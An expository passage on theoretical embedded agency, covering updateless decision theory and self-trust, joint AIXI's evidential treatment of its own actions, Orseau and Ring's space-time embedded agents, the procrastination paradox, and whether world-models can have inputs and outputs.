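The Löbian obstacle depends on proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong gave no positive result, so the paper sketches several for agents that maximise expected utility. It defines trust in terms of modification: an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when it has the chance.

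Their agents use Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). Roughly, a UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy at the start, with a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent using this version never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's utility depends on how it behaves and not on how it reaches its decisions. For every policy that includes rewiring the agent, there is then another that produces the same outward behaviour without the rewiring and is just as good.

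Unlimited computing power makes self-trust easy here only because the agent leaves no decisions to its later selves. With two actions and 20 possible observations, it has to compare $2^{20}$ policies, or about a million. With 100 possible observations, the number rises to about $10^{30}$. Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes the whole policy, so no part of the agent has to trust another.

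The earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time and doesn't need to know what the agent will do in other situations, but an agent using it can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice. It knows which press it is making, but its memory of the first is erased before the second. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, it expects \$4 from red and \$2 from green, so it presses red. Green is better only if it thinks that chance is below two thirds.

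Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.0 also has no strict preference for modifying itself, assuming that such coordination failures don't occur. They consider that assumption too strong, since the agent then trusts itself only because they have assumed that it judges its own decisions to be good. They then look for weaker assumptions that would make the agent reason about its later choices. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this work, but neither of the two theorems about self-modification shows how an agent could justifiably trust a more capable successor whose choices it can't foresee.

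### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI, whose hypotheses predict its actions as well as its observations, has unlimited computing power and doesn't reason by proof. After a history $h$ and a new action $a$, the weight of hypothesis $\nu_i$ is proportional to

$$w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a)$$

where $w_i$ is its prior weight. A hypothesis therefore gains weight if it predicted the agent's own action well. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates as well as by what it causes.

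Suppose there are two hypotheses with equal weight. In the first, the agent presses right 90% of the time, and in the second it presses right 10% of the time. The reward is 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, whatever the agent does, so ordinary AIXI would be indifferent. Joint AIXI treats its own action as evidence about which world it is in, so it expects a reward of 0.9 if it presses right and 0.1 if it presses left, and it presses right.

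Joint AIXI never has to divide by zero, because its universal prior gives every finite history some positive probability. But it lacks a guarantee that ordinary AIXI has. For example, in the simple environment described earlier, where every observation copies the action before it, ordinary AIXI's total log loss stays below a fixed limit whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's prior gives to all the correct observations together shrinks to zero, so its total log loss grows without bound.

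This is a worst-case result, because Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them. They conjecture that joint AIXI's prior does much better than the ordinary prior on some other histories, because it uses the actions differently.

Their positive result for the rescaled prior has strict conditions. A program must always be able to determine from the history whether the next symbol follows the rule and, if so, what it will be. Forecasts of the symbols that follow the rule then converge to certainty, even if the rest of the sequence has no computable pattern. Deterministic environments meet these conditions as long as they keep producing observations. Whether the result extends to random environments is an open question, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. The theorem also gives no bound on how long convergence takes.

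They mention another prior that might work better. It uses the same hypotheses but updates their weights only on how well they predict observations, not actions. In the example with the two worlds, pressing right would no longer count as good news. This prior's forecasts are never worse than ordinary AIXI's by more than a constant factor, so it keeps the guarantee that joint AIXI loses. Joint AIXI thus loses the guarantee because of how it uses its own actions as evidence, even though it has more computing power than any program.

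### Agents that the world computes

Joint AIXI models its actions as part of the world, but its calculation still takes place outside the world, so nothing in the world can damage its memory or change how it chooses. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this protection in two steps.

Orseau and Ring first put the agent's code and memory inside the environment, while an outside device with unlimited computing power runs the code. At each step, the agent proposes a new version of itself, and the environment determines the next version. It can accept the proposal, change part of it or delete the agent. They point out that no agent can then match every other agent's long-run performance in all environments. For each agent, there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, but gives every other agent 1. More computing power doesn't help,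 because the reward depends on the agent's code, whatever the agent does. The fairness assumption in *Understanding Trust* excludes such environments.

The second step removes the outside device, so that the environment itself runs the agent. If the environment is a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, the agent starts as a pattern in a small square of cells. Its goal might be to keep part of the pattern, which Orseau and Ring call its heart, intact for as long as possible while patterns called gliders approach from outside. The rules that move the gliders also carry out the agent's thinking. The agent needs no separate limit on its computing time, because the environment determines how much it computes.

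Orseau and Ring define the best agent as the initial program $\pi_1$, of at most $l$ bits, with the highest value $V(\pi_1)$, where

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the state of the agent at time $t$, $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence of its states through time $t$, and $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence before $t$. The function $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state according to the best available model of the world, $u$ is the utility, and $\gamma_t$ is the importance of time $t$. The formula adds up expected utility over all the futures that could follow from the initial program. Unlike AIXI's formula, it has no maximum over later actions, because the environment determines everything after the first step.

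The only choice is therefore which $\pi_1$ to use, and somebody other than the agent makes it. Orseau and Ring accept this, writing that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise "genuine choice". They add that the programmers are part of the environment too. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory defines intelligence using a superintelligent designer who considers the world from outside, whereas an embedded agent can't step outside the universe to decide how to think.

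The five-and-ten problem illustrates the objection. A designer can run one program that takes the five and another that takes the ten, and install the second because it earns more. Both programs exist, so the designer can compare them directly, but the agent in the problem has to ask what would happen if it did something it doesn't do. Orseau and Ring say that their framework circumvents self-reference, since the best program will deal with it only as far as doing so is useful. Their framework identifies the agent one would want but doesn't explain how that agent reasons.

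To Wyeth and Hutter, the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is useful as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Finding the best program also takes far more computation than running it. If the program length $l$ is 100 bits, there are about $10^{30}$ programs to compare.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) puts a logic-based agent into this framework. The agent treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment, and again faces the problem of whether to trust them. If it trusts them too easily, it may put off an important task forever, a problem the paper calls the procrastination paradox.

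Suppose the agent has to make sure that somebody presses a button on some day, and may wait whenever it can prove that this will happen. It also assumes that whatever its later versions prove is true. On Monday, it reasons that Tuesday's version will either press the button or wait. If that version waits, it must have proved that somebody will press it later, so somebody will. Either way the button gets pressed, so Monday's version waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Without the assumption about later proofs, the agent faces the Löbian obstacle instead.

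The paradox arises only when the agent has endless time. If Friday is the last possible day, Friday's version of the agent has no successor to rely on, so it presses the button, and the earlier versions were right to wait.

### Inputs and outputs in the model

Michael Cohen, a researcher who has worked on agents similar to AIXI, argued that a model of the world may have inputs and outputs even though the world has none. He was replying to the objection that theories with inputs and outputs can't apply to embedded agents if nothing in physics marks where an agent begins and ends.

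A robot's model, for example, might describe the whole universe, including the robot's own body. To predict the effect of a command, the robot sets the state of the motors in the model and reads off what the camera will show. In the real universe, the motors' state follows from earlier events, and nobody sets it from outside. The model can still forecast correctly as long as the robot's circuits reliably turn its decisions into motor commands. A participant in one forum debate similarly argued that any line between agent and environment is arbitrary but may still be useful.

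Others objected that an agent like AIXI will fail to consider that the machine running it can be disrupted. Cohen's point partly answers this. A model with inputs and outputs can include the fact that after an anvil falls on the robot, the camera stays dark and no command has any effect. If such a model has enough weight, an agent that wants rewards will avoid the anvil. But the agent can't learn this by trying it, so it has to infer the danger from other evidence. It also plans as if it will keep choosing by the same rule, so a drug that changes how it thinks can appear in the model only as something that interferes with its commands.

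The reply helps most with the five-and-ten problem. An agent whose model treats its action as an input can set that input to "take the ten" and calculate that it would earn \$10, even if it is certain that it will take the five. It doesn't need to divide by the probability of its own action or prove anything about its own program. It avoids both by leaving the cause of its choice out of the model, so it can miss that a twin, or an interviewer who has read its code, responds to that same cause.
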